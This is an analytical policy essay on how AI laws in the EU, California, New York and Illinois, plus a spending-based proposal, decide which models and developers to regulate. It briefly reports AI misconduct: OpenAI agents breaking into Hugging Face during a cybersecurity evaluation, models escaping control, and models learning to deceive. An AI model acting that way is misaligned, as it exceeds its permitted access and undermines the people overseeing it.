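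By one estimate, distillation and related ways of reusing a model can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and those who made it wanted regulators to correct for that saving. The Commission instead explicitly excluded the teacher model from the count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the teacher as part of the project. They cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, which left out the cost of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned.

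Another technique is model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76% of the compute. Under the Commission's rule on existing weights, the smaller model's training now counts, but the developer still gets more capability for each operation it reports.

The count excludes inference compute, except when a model is producing private training data. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual at inference can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. The possible savings are larger for mathematics and coding, but they require even more inference compute. Because every question a user asks needs this extra compute, the approach suits a few valuable problems better than a free chatbot.

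The fourth technique is fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected data. If the original provider does it, the compute counts toward the model's total. If another company does it, that company becomes the provider of a new model only when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as happening only in exceptional circumstances. Pistillo and Villalobos found that performance improved by about 2%, a statistically significant gain, once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute. They proposed a 15% cut-off for the American rules of the time.

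The one-third rule leaves a small gap just below the threshold. A company could take a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and add 2.9 × 10^24 of its own. The total would be 1.19 × 10^25, above the threshold, but the company would not normally be the new model's provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The same is possible for any model below the threshold that was trained with more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. For the largest models, the rule hardly applies to anyone. Someone modifying a model of Grok 4's size would need about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP to become a provider, which is more than nearly any developer has used to train a whole model. The Commission calls the rule forward-looking and admits that few modifications meet it now.

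Some of these gaps are deliberate. A firm can't know the compute behind every public dataset it downloads, and counting safety testing would discourage it. Casper and colleagues accept both exclusions and would also exempt fine-tuning that only reduces risk, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission counts such fine-tuning because it changes the model's parameters. But they would consider counting open resources that the same developer released in the previous six months. A rule like that for synthetic data would stop the developer in the example from getting under the line by publishing its data.

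### Why use a compute line at all

A regulator has to weigh the loopholes against the alternatives. Besides the advantages that Erben and colleagues listed, compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number, so the law needs one threshold where it might have needed two. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present, and has left open using benchmarks later.

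Compute thresholds also spare small developers, which is much of their political appeal. By a rough calculation, nearly all university groups and most young companies still cannot afford to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a well-funded start-up could. The Commission's guidelines give an H100 chip a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and assume that training achieves half of it. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or two months on 4,000 chips, and costs about $11 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour. OpenAI's entire compute stock at the end of 2025 could in theory have done the same work in about three hours.

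The objection that compute thresholds become outdated is therefore hard to dismiss. When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, the largest known model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or five times the threshold. Grok 4's training compute is fifty times the threshold. This growth is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because models below it can do more each year. A regulator who raises it to keep up with the largest models will also exempt some models whose abilities would have alarmed people in 2023.

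### How many models will cross

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the world's total AI compute and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. They assigned 40% of that compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

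They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. They assumed that models within a factor of ten of the year's largest would continue to account for about 90% of the total. The largest model itself accounted for between 5% and 50%. They then drew random models of each size until the compute ran out, and repeated the process 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges.

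| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% range. This is limited support because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. Also, no model passed 10^25 FLOP before 2023, so the test provides very little evidence of the method's accuracy at the European threshold.

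The early counts are reasonably close to the forecast. The method gives 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-April 2025 Epoch AI's count was 30, six of them from the previous two months. At that rate of three new models a month, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the median forecast but within the range. Two models had passed 10^26 by mid-April 2025. Steady growth between Epoch AI's projections for the start of 2027 and the start of 2030 would give about 106 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028, somewhat more than Kumar and Manning's median of 81.

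Kumar and Manning expect their medians to be too low, since the database behind them leaves out less notable models. But not every model in these counts has a provider with European duties. Some are available only in China, and some image and video models may not qualify as general-purpose. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Successful rebuttals would further reduce the number of models covered.

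### A line that moves

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold tied to the largest model so far. For example, a regulator could look up the largest known training run at the start of each quarter and cover every new model within a factor of ten of it. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% ranges spanning 6 to 35 over the period. The fixed European threshold would add about 32 models in 2026 and 48 in 2028, judging by the differences between the yearly medians. The moving threshold would stay close to the ten to twenty models that Erben and colleagues want covered.

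With Grok 4 as the largest known model, the line would be at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would keep a regulator's workload steady but be harder for developers to plan around. A company might start training a model above the line and finish below it because a rival had completed a larger one in the meantime. If one company trained a model twenty times the size of any other, every other developer's new models would fall below the line at once. The line would also depend on figures that the largest developers don't have to publish.

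Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between a fixed and a moving line depends partly on what makes a model dangerous. If a given level of ability is enough to help someone build a weapon, it is still enough after better models appear, and a moving line would exempt such models too early. If the worry is new abilities that nobody has studied yet, only the models near the frontier matter and a moving line fits well. The EU has combined the two approaches slightly awkwardly, with a definition of high-impact capabilities that moves with the frontier and a presumption that stays at a fixed number until the Commission changes it.

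### The threshold in December 2026

The Commission can amend the threshold to reflect the state of the art without a new law. Article 51 lets it do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. It added that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the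 Commission still had not committed to one.

As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The July amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change it, and the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51 still gives that figure. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII, so no one has yet tested the 10,000-user presumption.

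The Commission could now enforce a designation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, order providers to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the first choice, with these powers to be used if talks are not enough. Those talks are with companies that have already notified the Commission, and nearly all of them will have done so because of their models' training compute.

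## California, New York and Illinois: training compute plus revenue

Three American states sort frontier developers first by training compute and then by revenue. California did so first with SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definitions, and their laws start to apply on 1 January 2027.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws, sets thresholds for both training compute and revenue. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) also had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

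The compute threshold is ten times the EU's. Only computing power that the developer has used or intends to use counts, so a start-up that fine-tunes another company's very large model isn't covered. Training is enough to qualify, even if nobody outside the company uses the model. The trading firm in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, which keeps a powerful model to itself, might avoid the EU's rules, but it would be a frontier developer in California if the model were general-purpose.

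### Duties at each step

| Under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | The same, plus summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about its own safety framework |
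| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes, and give them an anonymous internal channel |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes, with a review every year |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, normally every three months |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The duties at the first step are light. Much of the basic transparency report is information a company would put on a product page anyway. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold would break the law by concealing a serious incident, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. Employees can still sue a developer of either size for retaliation.

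These requirements all concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework only has to cover the developer's frontier models. A small but capable model like o1-mini would probably be outside it, even though OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million.

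### From training cost to revenue

The revenue test replaced a test based on the cost of training. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, available from AGORA, introduced the cost test. The bill covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing would have cost over $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. It also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

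The two main conditions, 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million, nearly coincided. On the same assumptions that put the cost of reaching the EU's threshold at about $11 million, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million. If the price of computing halved, $100 million would buy about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, and the cost condition would determine which models were covered. The effective compute threshold would have risen as computing got cheaper, without an amendment to the law.

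Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Critics cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) added that the bill could not bring in other measures as the technology changed, so it might cover routine work while missing efficient models with worrying abilities. These objections apply about equally well to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The main difference is that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required safeguards.

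New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025 that kept the cost test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The definition also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. A "large developer" was a company that had trained at least one frontier model of either kind and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models.

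That last condition affected only companies that distilled other developers' models, because a company that had trained a full-sized frontier model had by definition already spent $100 million. A company making distilled models for $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to qualify. The distillation clause would therefore have applied mostly to the cheaper models of companies that the bill already covered, and relatively little to small imitators.

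Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In her signing memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They repealed the original article and put California's definitions in its place. The new text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

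| Law or bill | Which models count | Which developers have the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or large fine-tuned versions | Any developer of such a model |
| RAISE Act, original | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled versions costing over $5 million | Those with over $100 million of total compute cost |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Those with over $500 million of revenue |
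| RAISE Act, amended | Over 10^26 operations | Those with over $500 million of revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Those with over $500 million of revenue |

The change mostly narrowed the class of large developers, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says, but it also brought some companies in. Start-ups with expensive models and few sales moved into the lighter class, and distilled models are no longer covered unless they pass 10^26 operations themselves. However, a company with $1 billion in revenue that trained a model above 10^26 operations for $60 million would not have been covered by the original bill, and it is a large frontier developer under the amended one.

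The amendments also weakened the law for the companies that remained covered. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amendments also removed the original bill's ban on large developers deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York is still stricter than California on incident reporting, requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

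### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final act left them out.

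The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act's safety and transparency rules, including the duty to follow its own framework, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with any necessary redactions. Crossing $500 million in revenue therefore brings a heavier burden in Illinois than in California, which does not require an outside check of a large developer's compliance.

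The three states' laws cover nearly the same developers. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Illinois does not exempt universities. A large private university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year, so one in Illinois would need a yearly audit if it trained a model above 10^26 operations. This is not an immediate concern, because such a training run would cost over $100 million.

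Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those that focus on publishing safety frameworks, and some bills now before Congress borrow the states' wording.

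### What $500 million stands for

Revenue is meant to show that a company can afford to comply. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise annually on whether the definition of a large developer still fits "well-resourced frontier developers". The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". That phrase combines size with distance from the frontier, although a small company can be at the frontier.

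The Department of Technology has to consider how early, simply and verifiably a company can establish its status, and revenue does well on all three. Listed companies already publish audited figures, and because the test uses the previous calendar year, a company can know in January whether it will count as large for the whole year. Training compute is harder to verify because developers don't have to publish it.

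Revenue, though, is an incomplete measure of what a company can afford because it leaves out profits and savings. A company that takes in $600 million and spends $2 billion exceeds the revenue threshold, while one with no sales and $2 billion in the bank does not.

Revenue is also a proxy for market presence, but the test counts revenue from any source. A carmaker that trained one very large model for its factories would be a large frontier developer because of its car sales. The test includes affiliates' revenue, so Google's advertising revenue would make Google DeepMind large even if DeepMind had never sold anything. A start-up in which Google held a minority stake without control would be judged on its own revenue.

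Revenue can also be a poor guide to the number of users. A developer that gave away an open-weight model might reach millions of people and earn almost nothing. Even for paid products, whether a developer meets the revenue threshold can depend on its accounting. If customers spend $600 million on a developer's models through a cloud company, a developer that books all of it, as Anthropic does, is over the threshold, while one that books only a 20% share, as OpenAI did on Microsoft's sales until 2026, has $120 million and is well under. The three acts do not define gross revenue, so they leave open which amount counts.

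Revenue has the weakest connection to danger, because a company's sales don't make its model better at helping someone build a weapon. California's legislature acknowledged this in the act, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the thresholds.

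### The investors' case

The fullest argument for revenue thresholds comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so gains if the law exempts them. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that cost and compute tests cannot separate start-ups from large companies, because both need to build expensive models to compete. A company with large revenue has a product in use and can pay for lawyers and auditors. They also argue that the market will become more concentrated if compliance costs keep small companies away from the frontier.

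They also argue that nobody can say what a model cost when several companies built it in stages. Their example is a small model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's open-weight Llama on reasoning examples from a larger DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, but that all the research behind it cost close to $1 billion.

Appenzeller and Perault warn that a $100 million threshold would cover many start-ups if it included research costs, and estimate that up to 90% of the true cost comes before the final training run. This is a good argument against a badly drafted cost test, but a weaker one against the tests legislators wrote. The original RAISE Act counted only the computing for the final run. SB 53 also avoids much of the problem of shared models, because a developer counts only the computing power it used itself.

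Their other objection is that compute thresholds go out of date. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a later conversation between the same two people, Appenzeller calls any fixed number "a time bomb" because AI chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years and hobbyists will eventually be able to train a covered model at home. Training with 10^26 operations at home is still some way off, since one H100 would need about 6,400 years at half its peak speed and a chip a thousand times faster would need more than six. Epoch AI's projection of over 200 models by 2030 suggests that the threshold will cover many ordinary companies long before then. SB 53's revenue test would then keep most small companies out of the heavier class.

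The level of a revenue threshold matters as much as the decision to use revenue as a measure. Appenzeller and Perault consider a Colorado proposal of $5 million far too low and suggest considering much larger figures, including a Texas proposal of $100 billion. Based on 2025 revenue, the Texas threshold would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a threshold might protect start-ups, but a frontier AI law that exempted those two companies would miss much of the development it was meant to regulate.

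### A fast-growing firm and a firm without sales

a16z considers even a $500 million threshold too low in some cases. In the later conversation, Appenzeller and Perault mention a company with few employees that reached $500 million in annualised revenue after about 15 months. They object that California would put such a company in the same class as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

This would be true only if the company had also trained a model above 10^26 operations. Many successful start-ups build on other developers' models, so the revenue test would never apply to them. Annualised revenue also differs from a year's revenue because it assumes that the current rate of sales lasts for twelve months. Suppose a company opens in January 2026 and its monthly sales grow by the same amount each month, reaching an annualised $500 million at the end of March 2027. It takes in about $217 million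 in 2026 and $617 million in 2027, so it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2028, nine months after reaching that rate.

By then the company could probably afford to comply. Ten compliance staff at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, about half a percent of its 2027 revenue and less than 3% of the cost of one training run above the threshold. An audit would add to this cost, and in a company with a few dozen employees, the distraction could be a more serious problem than the expense. Appenzeller describes start-ups of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. Such a team would not face SB 53's heavier duties until it had a very large model and half a billion dollars in sales.

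The revenue test works less well for a well-funded firm without sales. According to Appenzeller, a couple of doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million. Suppose a better-known team raises $2 billion, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only for its own research. It would have to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements and protect whistleblowers. Because it has not released the model, it would not have to publish even the basic transparency report. It also would not need a safety framework or have to tell the state about risks from its internal use of the model.

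The original RAISE Act would have treated this firm as a large developer. It also counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and testing, so the firm would have needed a written safety protocol before using the model for other purposes.

a16z sees the exemption as a benefit, since Perault wants start-ups to be able to compete at the frontier. But the exemption is hard to justify by the cost of compliance, because a firm with $2 billion can hire a compliance team more easily than one with $600 million in sales and heavy losses. If the law is meant to prevent catastrophes, the exemption leaves out the kind of developer that outsiders know least about. It could also last for some time after a firm started selling. A firm that released its first product in January 2027 and had 100 million users by the summer would have the lighter duties until at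 least January 2028.

### Which companies count as large

No official list of large frontier developers exists yet. Unlike the EU, California does not require a company to declare its status or report its training compute. A published safety framework is weak evidence that a company is a large frontier developer, because the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily before SB 53, as the act notes. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that the Illinois law covers, and a16z names Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in connection with California's law. These are outsiders' readings, and no state has confirmed them.

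From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement must identify the company and its main owners, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Both states will publish the names of the companies that file and divide the cost of running the scheme among them. Neither requires the statement to include training compute, so outsiders will find it difficult to check a company that stays off the lists because it puts its largest model's training compute at just under 10^26 operations.

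## Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate by research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose choosing which AI developers to regulate by how much they spend on AI research, whereas California, New York and Illinois use revenue. In the basic version of the proposal, the law would apply regardless of which models a company had trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan had five to ten American companies in mind. The Carnegie Endowment published their paper in July 2025, a few months before California enacted SB 53. They call the proposal exploratory and leave open what covered companies should have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

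### The case for targeting companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan start with dangers that don't come from a model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so poorly that a foreign adversary steals it and trains powerful models of its own. The developer might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or secretly scrap its internal safeguards against such people. A law about how developers handle their large models would not cover these failures.

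Models can also be more dangerous together than alone. Suppose a developer has a very capable autonomous agent and a much weaker model, and only the weaker one contains secret information about biological weapons. The combination could be dangerous, yet the weaker model might be far below any compute threshold. Hundreds of small models working in parallel raise the same problem. Faults can also spread within a company. If a developer uses a model with the wrong goals to build its next models or watch for intruders, the damage can reach everything that model works on.

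Outsiders see little of what developers do with models internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary written that month, cited the episode as a sign that the most capable models at any given time are those running inside the labs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's next premise is that training compute is getting harder to define. Developers once spent about 99% of it on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20% of the total. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, running it and training it become the same activity. A developer might also use a covered model to discover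 a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model with much less compute. The European Commission has settled some of these questions for Europe, but American states could each settle them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

The laws passed since then still have this problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute thresholds and found that they all count training and that none attaches a duty to inference. By contrast, a company's research budget includes the cost of developing a new technique, whether it uses computing power during training or afterwards.

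The last premise is that companies change more slowly than models. American law often regulates banks as companies and drugs as individual products, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking. Once a drug leaves the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it riskier, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous. A widely used AI system likewise needs constant attention from its developer, because people keep finding new ways to attack it.

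Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider regulating the uses of AI instead, but reject this as the main approach. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems had a material effect on access to jobs, loans and other services. They think a small firm might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users also can't do much about a model that learned during training to deceive people.

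The case for a spending trigger in particular depends on two of these premises, that spending is easier to define than training compute and that it stays useful for longer. Stolen algorithms and saboteurs are good reasons to impose duties on a whole company, but a law can do that and still decide which companies it covers based on their models. SB 53 partly works this way. It applies its compute threshold to individual models, but it also protects whistleblowers and makes large developers report on internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid would bring many of the same benefits and could be a sensible intermediate step.

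In its 2025 comments on the draft of the California report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argued instead that the special challenges of advanced models come from the models themselves, "not their creators (who vary considerably)". That seems right for a model that can help someone make a weapon, since it would help just as much if another company had trained it, but wrong for an unguarded algorithm. LawAI favoured compute thresholds as a first filter, paired with exemptions and tiered duties.

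### The billion-dollar trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the aim of matching or exceeding typical human thinking across many kinds of task. Spending on a narrow system, such as a bank's fraud detector, would not count.

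Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion threshold only as an illustration, and they suggest several variants. A law could count only spending on computing power, or it could set separate thresholds for computing and for research as a whole and cover companies that meet either one or only those that meet both. For example, a developer that spends $600 million on computing for research and $500 million on researchers, data and everything else has a total of $1.1 billion, which exceeds the threshold. It would be exempt if the law applied the same threshold to computing alone. If the law set both thresholds at $1 billion, it would cover the developer only if meeting either one were enough.

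A high spending threshold exempts small companies and lets regulators concentrate on a few large ones, which matters when governments have few technical experts. It also covers the well-funded firm without sales from the earlier example, which escapes the heavier state duties. That firm had raised $2 billion and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The training run would cost about $336 million under the cost assumptions used for the American thresholds. Another $664 million on staff, data and experiments would bring its spending to $1 billion, which is plausible given Appenzeller and Perault's estimate that up to 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final run.

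It is less clear whether the trigger would stay useful for longer. Although the list of leading companies changes slowly, their budgets change quickly. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, and about half of its computing went to research and training, so it probably spent around eight times the proposed $1 billion threshold on research computing alone. If other companies' budgets grow in the same way, many companies behind the frontier will eventually pass the threshold too. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that legislators would have to revise a spending threshold, though much less often than a compute threshold, and would find the changes easier to follow.

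As computing prices fall, more developers cross a compute threshold, but a developer can do more each year without crossing a spending threshold. At the prices assumed above, $900 million would already buy about 8 × 10^26 operations, more than Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, though a developer that spent it all on one training run would have nothing left for staff. This does little harm if the law is meant to cover whichever companies are at the frontier. It is a problem if a fixed level of ability is dangerous, because companies with ever smaller budgets will reach that level.

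### Two measures for two documents

After working in the Trump administration, Ball turned the idea into a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It proposed two separate tests, each requiring a developer to publish a different document.

| | Model specification | Safety and security framework |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | How the developer's models should behave | How the developer finds and limits catastrophic risks |
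| Measure | Monthly users in the United States | Spending on frontier AI research |
| Threshold | An average of 25 million over 12 months, if minors might use the product | $1 billion over the past 36 months |
| Who else must publish | Any developer of a language model designed mainly for children | No one |
| Ball's example of a company that probably meets only this test | Character.AI | Safe Superintelligence |

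A model specification would tell the public what a developer wants its models to do. It would list the rules that users cannot override and explain whose instructions take priority when a user and a business customer disagree. An annex would describe the protections for minors, including those against sexual content and help with self-harm. The developer would have to update it at least once a year and keep every earlier version online with an explanation of the changes.

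The safety framework resembles the one in SB 53. The developer would state which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, and what would make it stop training or deploying a model. The framework would also have to cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company.

*Be It Enacted*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses two companies to explain why the proposal has two tests. Ball thinks Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, probably has enough users to meet the first test, but it is unlikely to spend enough on research to meet the second. Parents might well want to know how a companion chatbot responds to a teenager who talks about suicide. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research and plans to release no product until it has built superintelligence. Parents would learn nothing from a specification for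 a product that nobody can use, but the public has an obvious interest in how the company handles the risks of trying to build it.

A law based only on users would miss Safe Superintelligence, one based only on spending would miss Character.AI, and one that required both would miss both companies. If meeting either test brought every duty, each company would have to write a document that made little sense for its business. The draft instead matches the threshold to the purpose of the law, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. Harm from a chatbot's ordinary behaviour grows with the number of people who talk to it, and research spending is a rough sign that a company may be developing abilities nobody has seen before.

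The same reasoning applies at a smaller scale to the rule for children's products, which has no minimum number of users because a chatbot made for children could seriously harm a few thousand of them.

The user test also has gaps. It counts individuals in the United States who have started an "authenticated session or API call" with the developer's system, so it may not count someone who uses a chatbot without signing in. Like the EU's counts of registered users, it could also miss people who use a model through another company's app or run an open-weight copy. A company that runs a chatbot on someone else's unmodified model is not a developer under the draft and would not have to provide a specification, however many users it has. The Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the law, could write rules on how to measure users.

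Ball's draft is stricter on spending than the version in the Carnegie paper. A company that spends a steady $350 million a year would pass Ball's threshold of $1 billion in 36 months, but never the Carnegie threshold of $1 billion in one year. Growing companies also qualify sooner under Ball's draft. Suppose a start-up spends $100 million in 2026, $300 million in 2027 and $700 million in 2028, at an even rate within each year. It would pass Ball's threshold in November 2028. Under the Carnegie wording, it would still be exempt at the end of 2028, but the law would apply from January 2029 if it planned to spend more than $1 billion that year.

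The draft is also a political bargain, since it would bar states for three years from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. Hyperdimensional calls the two documents a modest concession in return for that pause because many companies already write both, though only OpenAI was publishing its specification at the time.

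### Splitting a company into pieces

A developer could avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. For example, a developer with a research budget of $1.2 billion could set up three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each, keeping each one below a $1 billion threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with this trick. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners responsible for a company that exists mainly to shield them. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies, and labour law can treat firms with shared management and ownership as one employer. Banking rules take into account who controls a company. They add that evasion would be unusually easy to spot because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

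Veil piercing is usually slow and uncertain, however, and a regulator needs to know in advance who must comply. Ball's draft would therefore combine the users or spending of affiliates. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. Control means holding at least 25% of the votes, having the right to appoint most of the board, or otherwise exercising a controlling influence. So the three subsidiaries would count as one company with a budget of $1.2 billion.

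A fixed percentage makes the rule easy to apply, but it can also cover small companies. Suppose a start-up spends $20 million a year on frontier research, and a large technology company that spends $5 billion holds 30% of its votes. Read literally, the draft adds the two budgets together, so the start-up needs its own safety framework. If the investor held 20% and had no other influence, the start-up would have no obligations. California's definition of an affiliate has no such percentage, so a minority investor counts only if it actually has control. Ball's version leaves less room for dispute, and a start-up could avoid the problem by selling the investor fewer voting shares or giving it non-voting shares.

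Affiliate aggregation does not cover independent companies that share the work. Four unrelated firms could each spend $300 million on different parts of the same model, and all four would be exempt. A test of company spending avoids Appenzeller and Perault's problem of working out what a jointly built model cost, because each developer counts only its own money. But it also lets a company build on another's expensive work and remain exempt.

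### What counts as research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan give a single answer to the objection about accounting tricks and sham subsidiaries. It works better for the subsidiaries, because even an accountant acting in good faith has to decide what counts as research spending and when to record it.

Ball's draft relies on GAAP, the standard American accounting rules, and counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research. It lists data, staff and contracted services and leaves out general overheads. It does not mention computing hardware, the largest cost for many developers. Rented computing power presumably counts as a contracted service, but it is less clear whether chips that a developer buys would count.

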